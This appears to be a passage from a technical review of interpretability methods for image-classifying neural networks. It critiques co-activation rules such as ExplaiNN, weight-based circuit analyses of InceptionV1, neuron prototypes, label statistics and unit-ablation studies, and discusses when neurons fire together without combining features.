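For one first-layer neuron in a network trained on images of clothing, the search returned a 5-of-13 rule, a 3-of-4 rule or a single condition, depending on β. Because the neuron has 25 inputs, these rules have complexities of about 0.49, 0.14 and 0. The paper gives their errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these may be fractions mislabelled as percentages, in which case the errors would be 2.5%, 4.3% and 13%. The same mistake seems to affect the last layer of the digit network, where the text gives an error of 0.013% but the detailed results imply about 1.3%.

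Rules worked best for the output layer. The next table shows that layer's results for three convolutional networks, with no complexity penalty and with β = 0.1.

| Training images | Accuracy, no penalty | Complexity | Accuracy, β = 0.1 | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 99.6% | 0.70 | 98.7% | 0.06 |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 99.3% | 0.28 | 98.8% | 0.06 |
| Faces (Olivetti) | 100% | 0.03 | 99.9% | 0.024 |

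The digit network's output layer has 128 inputs, so a complexity of 0.06 is about that of a 3-of-9 rule. A few neurons can therefore predict each output well, but the accuracies are less impressive than they look. Each digit makes up about a tenth of the images, so a rule that always answers "no" would be right about 90% of the time. For the Olivetti set, which has 40 people, it would be right 97.5% of the time.

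The hidden layers were much harder to describe with rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared three versions of a digit network with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 128 neurons. They used the network's actual activations as inputs to each layer's rules, so errors in one layer did not carry over to the next. With either ReLU or tanh (a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1), the dense layer was much less predictable than the convolutional layers. Only the output layer had rules that the researchers considered both accurate and simple enough.

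Training also affected the results. Rules for the first three layers could be much simpler in the tanh network than in the ReLU network, with similar error. In a third network, the first three layers learned to reconstruct the images before the output layer learned the digits. Its dense layer was easier to describe than those of the other two networks, but no rule, however complex, accurately described its output layer.

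The researchers suggest that many inputs to the dense layer matter together but have too little effect individually to belong in a rule. Their search could also have missed better rules. In small networks without convolutions, the search found rules that were about one to three percentage points less accurate than those from a slower search for optimal rules of similar complexity. The dense layer also had no ReLU or tanh, so its neurons have no natural "off" state, and a rule about whether they are active may suit them poorly.

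These findings are evidence against the idea that a typical hidden neuron depends on just a few earlier ones, at least in these small networks, but they are consistent with neurons combining larger groups. They also suggest a possible weakness in ExplaiNN's chains. The link from a label to a few neurons in FC7 resembles the output-layer rules that worked well, but the link from FC7 to FC6 joins two hidden dense layers, where short rules may leave out much of what determines a neuron's activity.

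### The car detector

Weights show directly which earlier units affect a later one, and from which positions. The weights from one earlier unit to one later unit form a small grid, with one weight per position. The earlier unit's activity at a position excites the later unit if the weight there is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

Olah and colleagues used such grids to show how InceptionV1's car detector, in a layer called mixed4c, looks for windows above wheels. An invented 3×3 example shows how this works. Suppose the grid for windows has 1s in the top row, 0s in the middle and −1s at the bottom, and the grid for wheels has the reverse. If each earlier unit has an activation of 1 at one place and the bias is 0, the later unit receives these inputs:

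| Arrangement | From windows | From wheels | Total | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows at the top, wheels at the bottom | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wheels at the top, windows at the bottom | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Both at the top | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The windows and wheels must therefore be in the right places, not just present. BagNet adds up evidence from patches regardless of their arrangement, so it couldn't tell the right arrangement from a wrong one if the windows and wheels were in separate patches. Co-activation can't show that the later unit needs this arrangement, because the same units would be active together on ordinary cars either way.

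Many layers in InceptionV1 first reduce the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution and then apply a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution. For the published grids, Olah and colleagues multiply the weights of the two steps together, which ignores a ReLU between them. If that ReLU sets many values to 0, the real effect of an earlier unit can differ from the one in the grid.

The next layer spreads the car detector's output over several units that mainly seem to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than just passing it to a more refined car unit. Olah and colleagues consider this a case of superposition, because the network already had a fairly pure car detector and then mixed its output with other features.

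So a positive weight isn't enough to show that a deeper unit combines earlier ones. The weights from the car detector to these dog units are positive, but cars aren't parts of dogs. Interpreting a weight requires knowing what both units detect, which is much harder when units are polysemantic. If two connected units each have five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between those meanings, and researchers can't examine them separately.

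### Curves and dog heads

The curve detectors in an earlier layer, mixed3b, are a simpler case of building a whole from parts. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in a particular orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and detectors of smaller curves. Olah and colleagues found that when a small-curve detector and a large-curve detector have the same orientation, the positive weights between them form a curve. The large-curve detector is therefore excited by short pieces of curve along the path of the larger curve. Small curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it along the same path.

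The same pattern recurs for every orientation, with the weights rotated to match. This is hard to explain as coincidence, because nothing in the network's design requires filters to be rotated copies of each other. Olah and colleagues also found many smaller weights whose role they don't understand.

The dog-head circuit is more complex and spans four layers. InceptionV1 has mirrored pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads over three layers, and the pathways inhibit each other at each step. They then meet in units that respond to heads facing either way. Position matters here too. Units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only on the correct side, and the units that combine the two pathways have excitatory areas that extend in different directions, so that the snouts line up.

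The network could have done something simpler, such as detecting a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Olah and colleagues were surprised that it learned to treat the two directions separately. But they note that eyes, snouts and similar features can also reach the later head detectors by more direct routes, so finding the two pathways doesn't show how much of the final response depends on them.

The step that joins the pathways combines alternatives rather than parts, because a head facing left isn't part of a head facing right. Earlier layers do this too. Some units in the second layer of InceptionV1 detect an edge whichever side is darker, by combining a filter for dark-to-light edges with one for light-to-dark edges. Other units depend on the absence of a feature. Nearly all the large weights into a detector of black-and-white areas come from colour detectors and are negative.

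ExplaiNN would have difficulty finding such circuits from co-activation. If about half of the dogs in the images face left and half face right, each pathway would be active on only about half of the images that activate the joint unit, so a confidence threshold of 0.5 might exclude one or both pathways. ExplaiNN would probably also miss the colour detectors that inhibit the black-and-white detector.

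### Mapping whole classes automatically

Reading weights by hand is slow, and a large network has far too many of them. Summit, the system that Hohman and colleagues built, combines weights with activations to draw a graph for each of the 1,000 classes that InceptionV1 recognises. It uses the fact that a convolution adds up separate contributions from each earlier unit:

$$Y_j=\sum_i X_i * K_i^{(j)}$$

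Here X_i is the activation map of earlier unit i, K_i^(j) is the grid of weights from unit i to unit j, * means convolution, and Y_j is the resulting map for unit j. Each term in the sum is a map of what unit i contributes to unit j on the current image. Summit measures the influence of unit i on unit j by the highest value in this map.

For each image, Summit records the five earlier units that most influence each later unit. Across all images of a class, it counts how often each of these connections appears and how often each unit is among the most active in its layer. It then uses an algorithm called Personalized PageRank to score the units from both counts, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer.

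In the graph for white wolves, early detectors of fur, ears and eyes feed into later detectors of faces and bodies, as the usual description suggests. In the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, a less expected unit contributes to the class. It seems to detect hands holding a fish, and its inputs include units for scales, fish and people. InceptionV1 classifies tench accurately, perhaps partly because many photographs show an angler holding the fish.

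Summit's tench example and ExplaiNN's cloud example both include things outside the animal, but the evidence differs. ExplaiNN found only that neurons for clouds and neurons for dogs were active together. Summit's graph uses the weights, so it shows that the unit for people makes a relatively large contribution to the unit for hands and fish. The network therefore seems to combine these features, though the resulting unit represents a common scene instead of the parts of a fish.

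The number of important units also varies between classes. In mixed5a, one of the last layers, strawberries have a few strongly represented units, while drums have many weaker ones. Hohman and colleagues conclude that the network already has specific detectors for strawberries but must combine several object detectors to represent drums.

Summit's rankings can exaggerate how simple a connection is. Suppose at one position, five earlier units each contribute 10 to a later unit and another 50 each contribute 9. The five would fill the list but account for only 10% of the total. Taking the highest value also favours excitation, so inhibitory connections such as those between the two dog-head pathways can disappear from the graph. It discards position too, so two units whose influence peaks at opposite ends of an image could still appear as joint inputs to the same later unit.

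NeuroCartography starts from groups instead of single units. In its "concept cascade," the user selects a cluster of similar units, and the system sets every value in their activation maps to 1. It then passes this activity forward through the network's connections without using an image. When the researchers activated a "dog face" cluster in mixed4c, the cascade reached units in later layers for furry dog faces, black dog faces and bear faces, as well as concepts relevant to other breeds, such as the beagle.

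The cascade uses no image, so its clusters can't become active together just because their features appear in the same photographs. The cascade is therefore better evidence of a connection than shared activity is. However, real images never activate a dog-face cluster everywhere at once, and a later unit may depend on other inputs that the cascade leaves inactive.

Filling the whole map also removes information about arrangement. In the invented car example, the wheel grid has three weights of 1 and three of −1. If wheels are active everywhere, these weights cancel and the car unit receives no net input from them, even though wheels at the bottom would excite it. The cascade could therefore miss the connections that depend most on position. A more realistic version would activate the group in one place at a time, with the other inputs set to their values on a real image.

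### Were the circuits hand-picked?

Olah and colleagues chose which circuits to present, so striking examples such as the car detector may not be typical. They answer this concern best with the curve detectors, for which they list seven kinds of evidence. Images optimised to activate these units contain curves, and so do the photographs that activate them most strongly. The units respond to artificial curves in the right orientation, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When the researchers gradually rotate a photograph, one detector becomes inactive and the one for the next orientation becomes active.

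Those four tests concern what the units detect, and the other three concern the circuit. The weights into a curve detector can be read as a procedure for finding curves. The units that use its output detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a new circuit by hand, following their account of how the original works, and the new circuit behaved much like the original curve detectors.

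This last test is important because a plausible explanation of the weights can easily be wrong. If Olah and colleagues had misunderstood the main connections, their hand-made version would probably have failed. Its success shows that the connections they understood are enough to detect curves. The many smaller weights in the original may still matter, and the essay gives no figure for how closely the two versions match. Olah and colleagues also accept that the detectors could occasionally fire for another reason that none of the seven tests revealed.

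The evidence for the larger circuits is less complete. The essay reports no hand-made version of the car detector or the dog-head circuit, and describes editing the dog-head circuit's weights as future work. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet as well as InceptionV1, so these units aren't unique to one network. But they call their evidence on this point anecdotal, and finding the same kind of unit in another network doesn't show that the same weights produce it.

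Automatic methods reduce this problem because they apply one procedure to every class, although researchers still choose which of the resulting graphs to describe. A direct test would start with a random sample of units. For each unit, researchers could predict which earlier units it depends on and where, and how its response would change if they edited particular weights. Counting the failed predictions as well as the successful ones would estimate how common understandable circuits are, which a collection of good examples can't do.

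## When do neurons fire together without composing anything?

Two networks with different wiring can have the same neurons active on the same images, and ExplaiNN would then return the same rules for both. The following cases use invented tables of 1,000 images so that we know the wiring and can compare it with the rules. We calculate the numbers of bits with ExplaiNN's formulas and leave out the bits needed to describe the rules unless stated otherwise.

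### Things that share a photograph

Suppose a dog unit takes input only from a face unit, and both are active on the same 100 of 1,000 images. A grass unit in the same layer as the face unit is active on 80 of these images and on 180 of the other 900. The rule dog → {face, grass} has a confidence of 0.8, even though the grass unit's weight to the dog unit is 0. Comparing this confidence with chance doesn't rule out the grass unit, because it is active on only 26% of all images.

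The MDL score helps only a little. Encoding the grass column takes about 822 bits without a rule and 744 with the rule dog → grass, so ExplaiNN would accept the rule. It would probably not put the face and the grass in one tail, at least in a table with only these three units. The face unit is active on every dog, so it doesn't help predict which dogs are on grass. A shared tail would need about 90 bits, compared with 69 for two separate rules, and describing one rule instead of two saves only about 10 bits. ExplaiNN would therefore return dog → face and dog → grass, which don't show that the dog unit uses only the face.

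The dog unit is just as active on the 20 dogs that aren't on grass, so those images can settle the question. But some things almost never appear apart. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of dog eyes, which usually appear with dog faces, so it is hard to tell from photographs which of them a unit responds to. Researchers then have to edit the images or examine the network's weights.

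### Confidence in one direction

ExplaiNN's rules run from a later layer to an earlier one, so high confidence doesn't show that the earlier neurons are enough to activate the later ones.

Suppose a car unit is active on 50 images, and a wheel unit is active on those 50 and on 200 images of bicycles, lorries and prams. The rule car → wheel has a confidence of 1, but only 50/250 = 20% of the images that activate the wheel unit also activate the car unit. The rule still meets the scoring criterion because it shortens the encoding of the wheel column from about 806 bits to 717. Allowing for missing neurons doesn't prevent this, because the rule still runs from car to wheel.

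This problem is easy to fix because the same table contains the reverse confidence, which is most informative for groups of units. Suppose a window unit is active on 300 images, including all 50 with cars, and the wheel and window units are both active on 55. The car unit is then active on 20% of the images that activate the wheel unit, 17% of those that activate the window unit, and 91% of those that activate both. We would expect this pattern if the car unit combined the two, though it might instead respond to something else that appears only on cars. The M-of-N rules of Odense and d'Avila Garcez already work in this reverse direction.

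### Both parts or either part

Let A and B be two earlier units that output 0 or 1. One later unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1.5) and another computes ReLU(A + B − 0.5).

| A | B | ReLU(A + B − 1.5) | ReLU(A + B − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Only the unit with the bias of −1.5 needs both parts. But if A and B always appear together in the images, only the top and bottom rows occur, so the two units are active on the same images and get the same rules and score.

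ExplaiNN's threshold k, the number of tail neurons that must be active for a rule to hold, can't separate these cases. If A and B are both active whenever the later unit is, then k = 1 and k = 2 describe the data equally well, apart from any difference in the bits needed to record k. So k describes how reliably the tail neurons accompany the head, not how many of them the later unit needs.

Images with only one of the parts would distinguish the two units. Suppose A and B appear together on 90 images and separately on 5 each. The unit that needs both is active on 90 images and the other on 100. For the second unit, ExplaiNN would choose k = 1, which takes about 54 bits, over k = 2, which takes about 61. However, it would treat the ten images that show the difference as errors to correct, just as it treats noise. Checking the later unit on only the images with one part would be a better way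 to look for this difference.

### Neurons that respond to absence

A unit can also depend on earlier units that are inactive whenever it is active. Suppose a unit for Irish setters computes ReLU(coat − 2 × snout), where "coat" and "snout" are the outputs of detectors for reddish fur and spaniel snouts. On 100 photographs of setters, the coat detector outputs 1 and the snout detector outputs 0, so the setter unit is active. On 100 photographs of spaniels, both detectors output 1, so the setter unit outputs ReLU(−1) = 0. Without the snout detector, the setter unit would be active on all 200 photographs. Yet ExplaiNN can return only setter → coat, because the snout detector is never active on a setter.

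The "AND NOT" in ExplaiNN's husky example applies to class labels, not to silent neurons. Adding a column for "snout detector silent" would not be enough to capture the rule setter → NOT snout, because the rule would make the encoding about 250 bits longer under the simple scoring formula. The snout detector is silent on 900 of the 1,000 images, so its silence on setters is hardly surprising. Fire engine detectors are also silent on setters, and most of them are unrelated to the setter unit.

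In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied such units systematically. They define a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept to an image lowers the neuron's activation. A network can build such a neuron from a negative weight and a source of positive input, which can be another concept (like the coat) or the bias.

They tested every filter in the last layer before the classifier in VGG-19 and ResNet-50. For each filter, they took the 100 images that activated it most strongly and pasted a 48×48 patch into a random corner. The patches were either random or among those that activated the filter most or least. The table gives the average activation over all filters.

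| Patch | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches had a significantly different effect from random patches for all 512 filters in VGG-19 and 2,036 of the 2,048 in ResNet-50. In the other blocks of ResNet-50, the suppression was strong in the first and weaker in the middle two.

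These numbers probably overstate how much the filters rely on absence. The researchers searched for the patches that each filter responded to least, so some suppression was likely. The measure also appears to use values before ReLU, since some of the averages with larger patches are negative. A patch can therefore lower a filter's average by producing negative values in its own corner, which ReLU would set to 0, without weakening the response to the rest of the image.

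Hesse and colleagues also tested the effect on ResNet-50's predictions. For each correctly classified photograph, they found the most important filter and pasted eight of that filter's least activating patches near the border. This changed 84% of predictions, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one class may show another, which could change the prediction without any suppression. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, 8.2% of predictions changed, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore has a modest effect, at least when the patches target a single filter.

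The filters often seemed to rule out similar classes. For example, patches of Leonbergers, a large dog breed, suppressed a filter that was important for recognising Border collies. The researchers selected the patches in these examples by hand, and the full sets were more mixed.

The logical formulas of Mu and Andreas don't capture this kind of inhibition. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed NOT in these formulas, the average activation in VGG-19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same filters.

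Overlooking absence can also leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a network on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch next to it. A standard correction discouraged the network from using the patch as evidence for "benign". When the researchers put patches next to malignant lesions, the network correctly identified only 17% of them, because it still treated the patch as evidence against "malignant". Discouraging both uses raised this to 43%, which still left much of the bias in place.

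Researchers can find inhibitory inputs by reading negative weights or by searching for images that minimize a unit's value before ReLU. Hesse and colleagues also recommend using images of other classes to calculate which pixels count against a class, because a spaniel's snout, for example, can't show up as evidence against "setter" in a photograph that contains no spaniel.

### Weak and strong activations

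ExplaiNN treats outputs of 0.01 and 3 as the same. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(a + b − 1). On 40 images, a is 3 and b is 0.01, and on 60 others, a is 0.2 and b is 0. The later unit is active only on the first 40 images. The rules from this unit to a and to b both have a confidence of 1, although b makes up only 0.3% of a + b on those images.

The reverse confidences are even more misleading. The strength of a alone determines whether the later unit is active, but the table of 1s and 0s makes b look like the better predictor, because the later unit is active on all the images where b is active and on only 40% of those where a is.

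Neither the score nor the tolerance for missing neurons can fix this, because the activation strengths are discarded before the search begins. One remedy is to give each neuron several columns, such as "above 0", "above the median" and "in the top tenth". However, using three columns for each neuron in the earlier layer would multiply the worst-case time of the merging stage by 81. A faster remedy is to keep ExplaiNN's rules and multiply each tail neuron's average activation by its weight afterwards, which would show that b contributes almost nothing.

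### Copies that look like parts

Suppose a car unit is active on 100 images, and three earlier units that all detect wheels in the same way are active on the same 95 of those images and no others. ExplaiNN would put the three units in one tail, and the result could easily look like a car and three different parts of it.

Such copies score better than real parts. With separate rules, recording where each copy is active takes about 26 bits, or 79 for all three. With a shared tail, it takes 26 bits in total because the copies are always active on the same images. For detectors of wheels, windows and headlights, each inactive on a different five images, separate rules still take 79 bits, but a shared tail takes about 83. ExplaiNN would probably still merge these rules, because describing one rule takes fewer bits than describing three, but it would save far fewer bits than it does with the copies.

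ExplaiNN avoids redundant rules, but a single rule can still contain several neurons with the same function. Hod and colleagues' clusters have the same weakness.

Position can help distinguish copies from parts. Copies are active in the same places, while parts such as wheels and windows are usually in different places, so NeuroCartography's comparison of activation maps would separate many copies from parts. Dense neurons have no position, so researchers can instead compare their activation strengths across images, or look for images that activate one neuron but not the others.

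### Can people read prototypes?

Even when a rule reflects real connections, someone still has to work out what the neurons detect. Fischer and colleagues do this mainly from prototypes, which they acknowledge leave "room for interpretation". Several experiments have tested how much people learn from such images.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people either prototypes of an InceptionV1 filter or example photographs that strongly activate it, then asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 82% of the time with prototypes and 92% with the example photographs, where guessing would give 50%. They also answered faster and more confidently with the example photographs.

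This test was favourable because the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the filter's activations. Participants in the main comparison also saw nine images that activate the filter and nine that don't. In a second experiment, participants who saw only one activating image scored 65% with a prototype and 73% with a photograph. The figures for ExplaiNN's groups also show one prototype each, but those prototypes are for a different network and were made with a different method.

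Experts in this study did no better than people without experience of neural networks. Participants were also not significantly more accurate on filters picked for their clear prototypes than on random ones, so the careful selection of published examples may matter less than critics suspect, at least on an easy task.

Zimmermann and colleagues set a harder task that is closer to testing composition. They made two versions of a photograph, placing a 90×90 square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one and least in the other. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with prototypes, between 66% and 67% with the other kinds of example image, and 60% with no examples. Prototypes therefore helped people only a little in working out which part of an image a unit depends on.

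Scores on the easier task may also be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task for a ResNet-50 but replaced the strongly activating photographs with ones from the middle of the activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People still scored 60%, probably by ruling out the photograph that resembled the non-activating examples. Some of the 82% for prototypes may come from the same strategy.

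In their main study, Colin and colleagues asked people to point to where a feature was active or describe it in words, so people couldn't answer by ruling out a wrong option. The networks were vision transformers, not convolutional networks, and the features came from sparse autoencoders. People were most confident about the features of one network, DINOv2, but they were worst at locating these features and agreed least about what they showed. Features active in small regions tended to be easier to interpret. If this also holds for convolutional networks, examples chosen for being easy to understand will make a network look more local than it is.

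### How prototypes can mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks whose prototypes had nothing to do with how they process photographs. In one, they connected a new unit to existing feather and doughnut detectors and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images. On photographs, the classifier blocks the doughnut input, so the new unit responds to feathers. During prototype generation, it blocks the feather input, so the prototype shows a doughnut. Doing this for every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1 lowered its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

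Their other method needs no classifier. Prototypes activate units much more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added filters that respond only to activations stronger than any photograph produces. They gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same prototype without changing the network's accuracy.

Nobody is likely to have tampered with VGG-S in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They generated a prototype for each class and compared the activations it caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 means the prototype resembles photographs of its class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and 0 means it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. The prototypes scored close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and higher only after that. A prototype of a cat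 can therefore activate the cat output through different detectors than a photograph of a cat does. This is a particular problem for arguments about composition because they depend on what happens in those earlier layers.

Prototypes also have a mathematical limit. A prototype approximates the input that activates a unit most, and a function's maximum reveals little about its other values. For example, x and x¹⁰ both rise from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1, but at x = 0.8, x¹⁰ is only about 0.11. Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing both extremes of a unit isn't enough to reliably predict whether its activation on a new image is closer to the highest or the lowest value.

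This matters for ExplaiNN because its rules count every activation above 0, while its prototypes show what activates each group most strongly. A prototype may therefore poorly describe many of the images behind its rule.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using prototypes to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always combining them with other evidence such as photographs. By this standard, ExplaiNN's prototypes can suggest that some groups detect parts of a totem pole but can't establish it.

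Newer methods produce clearer images. *VITAL* (2025) reports that 58 study participants described its prototypes much more accurately than those of earlier methods. But a network may not process an easily described image the way it processes a photograph, so clearer prototypes still need the comparison that Geirhos and colleagues propose.

### Would other images give the same label?

A group's label, like the rule that found it, depends on the images used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a measured match between a neuron and a concept can be from its true value. For proportions such as precision and recall, the error is at most

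$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability 1 − δ, where N is the number of images that count towards the measure. The confidence of a rule is also a proportion, with N equal to the number of images on which its head is active. For the invented rule car → wheel, N is 50, so the error could be up to 0.19 at the 95% level. For wheel → car, N is 250 and the limit is 0.09.

These limits apply to a rule chosen in advance. To make them hold for every candidate rule in a search, Yan and colleagues divide δ by the number of candidates. There are 2⁷⁴ possible rules between the digit network's last two layers, so a rule would need to apply to about 2,750 images to keep the error within 0.1.

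Labels for rare concepts are especially difficult to evaluate. In a set of 10,000 images, a concept that occurs in 0.1% of them appears only ten times, and its estimated recall could be off by 0.43. Accuracy is more stable but can be almost meaningless. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a neuron was active on 5% of images, including 90% of those with a rare concept. The label for this concept had an accuracy of 95.08%, but a label for something that never appears would have had an accuracy of 95%.

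Yan and colleagues also propose bootstrapping, which means drawing many new sets of images from the original set, with replacement, and labelling the neuron again for each. This gives a set of labels that contains the best one with a chosen probability. Bootstrapping could also show how often ExplaiNN finds each rule, though running a six-hour search 100 times would take 25 days on one machine. A stable rule could still be misleading, since the search would find dog → grass almost every time.

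### Testing a label on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check neuron labels by generating new images. Their method, SIEVE, discards neurons whose strongest activations don't stand out from their typical ones. It clusters the images that most strongly activate each remaining neuron and uses a vision-language model to propose labels for each cluster. An image generator then makes pictures from each label, and SIEVE measures how often these activate the neuron strongly.

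The images that most strongly activated one neuron in a ResNet-18 suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of the beards activated the neuron 26% of the time, and pictures of the coats 98%. Across neurons in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50, SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect, an earlier automatic method, and 45% for Network Dissection. However, SIEVE uses the same test to reject labels, so part of its advantage comes from selection.

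A neuron can pass the test with generated pictures and still respond to other things, as in Sen Sarma and colleagues' test with images from the web. The generated pictures can also have the same problem as shared photographs. If the generator usually puts dogs on grass, a grass detector could pass the test for "dog".

Pictures that separate the two would be more informative. For the invented dog unit, a researcher could generate pictures of dogs indoors and of empty lawns. The face and dog units should then be active only on the dogs, and the grass unit only on the lawns.

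## What do interventions and data of known structure show?

Co-activation evidence comes from observing a network as it processes images. Researchers can also intervene by changing something, such as a weight, a unit or an object's surroundings, and measuring the effect. Another method is to train networks on artificial data whose parts and wholes are known in advance.

### Removing the weights that rules name

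Fischer and colleagues tested ExplaiNN's rules by intervening on VGG-S. For each ImageNet class, they took all the neurons in the last hidden layer that the rules linked to that class. They set the weights from these neurons to the class's output to 0 and measured how often the network still recognised the class. As a control, they removed equally large random sets of weights to the same output.

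Accuracy fell much more with the named weights than with random ones for every class, and it fell to 0 for most classes. The network then often chose a similar class, such as "monastery" for a palace or "dumbbell" for a barbell. Fischer and colleagues conclude that the rules capture information the network needs for classification.

But random weights are a weak control. Before the softmax, the score for class c is

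$$z_c=b_c+\sum_j w_{cj}\,a_j$$

where a_j is the activation of neuron j, w_cj is its weight to the class and b_c is the bias. If a neuron is silent, removing its weight changes nothing. If the weight is negative, removing it raises the score.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 neurons are active on a photograph of a palace, and each adds 0.2 to the palace score. A rule contains 20 neurons, all of them active, so removing their weights lowers the score by 4. A random set of 20 contains two active neurons on average, so removing its weights lowers the score by 0.4. The drop is ten times as large for the rule, even though its neurons are no more important than the other 80 active ones.

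A better control would use neurons that the rules don't name but that are active on the class about as often and as strongly. If removing their weights did less damage than removing the weights of the named neurons, the rules would reflect more than how active a neuron is.

An accuracy of 0 also doesn't mean the network has lost all its information about the class. If "palace" scores 12 and "monastery" scores 10, lowering the palace score by 3 changes the answer to "monastery". The intervention leaves every other score unchanged, so the answer becomes whichever class was second. Any large enough cut to the palace score would cause the same mistakes, so these mistakes show which classes the network gives similar scores but provide little evidence about the rules.

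The test also covers only the step from the last hidden layer to the output, while the claim that the network assembles a totem pole from its parts depends on earlier steps. A comparable test of an earlier step would remove the weights from a group in CONV5 to the FC6 neurons that a rule links to it, then check whether the FC6 neurons become less active than after a matched removal.

### Removing whole units

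Removing a unit means setting its output to 0 on every image, which can affect all classes at once. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used this method to test whether units that favour one class are especially important. They measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

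where μ_max is its average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on bedrooms and 1 elsewhere has a selectivity of 0.5.

Selective units were not especially important. In a digit network without convolutions, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from removal was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing selective units tended to do less damage. Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues warn that studying highly selective units, or making prototypes for them, may be misleading.

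However, they did not measure selectivity for features. A wheel detector may be active on cars, buses and bicycles, so it would have low class selectivity even if it responded only to wheels.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed individual units and measured the accuracy of each class separately. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points. Averaged over 365 classes, a 50-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

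Both studies found that removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that it did more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. The studies disagree about what this implies for studying single units. Zhou and colleagues argue that single units are worth studying because they specialise in small sets of classes, which overall accuracy does not show.

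Looking only at the worst-affected class can exaggerate this specialisation, because one of 365 classes will probably lose some accuracy by chance. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions, each of which mixes many units. In both AlexNet and an 18-layer ResNet, this reduced the worst-affected class's accuracy less than removing single units did, so chance alone does not explain the effect of removing single units.

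Training methods may explain some of the remaining difference between the studies. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation in most of their convolutional networks and found that it lowers class selectivity. Zhou and colleagues found that batch normalisation and dropout both spread information about a class over more units.

### From objects to scenes

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) removed groups of units from a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. For each class, they ranked the 512 units in the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on that class. They ranked the units on training images and tested the removals on different images, so the results don't just reflect a lucky choice of units.

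For ski resorts, the four most important units detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The next table shows how well the network distinguished ski resorts from other scenes, and how often it chose correctly among all 365 classes.

| Units removed | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
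| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The other classes gave similar results. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0%, close to guessing, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points.

This experiment is better evidence of composition than co-activation is. Snow, mountains and trees are parts of a ski resort scene, and the network's answer depends on the units that detect them. The experiment doesn't show which later units combine these detections, since two hidden dense layers lie between the detecting units and the output. It also doesn't show whether the arrangement of the parts matters, so the network might recognise a ski resort just as well with the snow above the trees.

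Bau and colleagues also intervened on a generative network, which produces images instead of classifying them. Activating 20 door units at chosen positions could add a door to a building, for example in place of a window, but not to a tree or the sky. The network's later layers therefore combine the door signal with information about its surroundings.

### What removal cannot show

Removing one unit may not reveal an important feature if other units also detect it. For example, removing one of two identical wheel detectors might do no damage, even if the network needs wheels to recognise cars. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that this redundancy can make the results of single-unit studies misleading. Removing whole groups of units helps, although the clusters that Hod and colleagues removed rarely specialised in particular classes.

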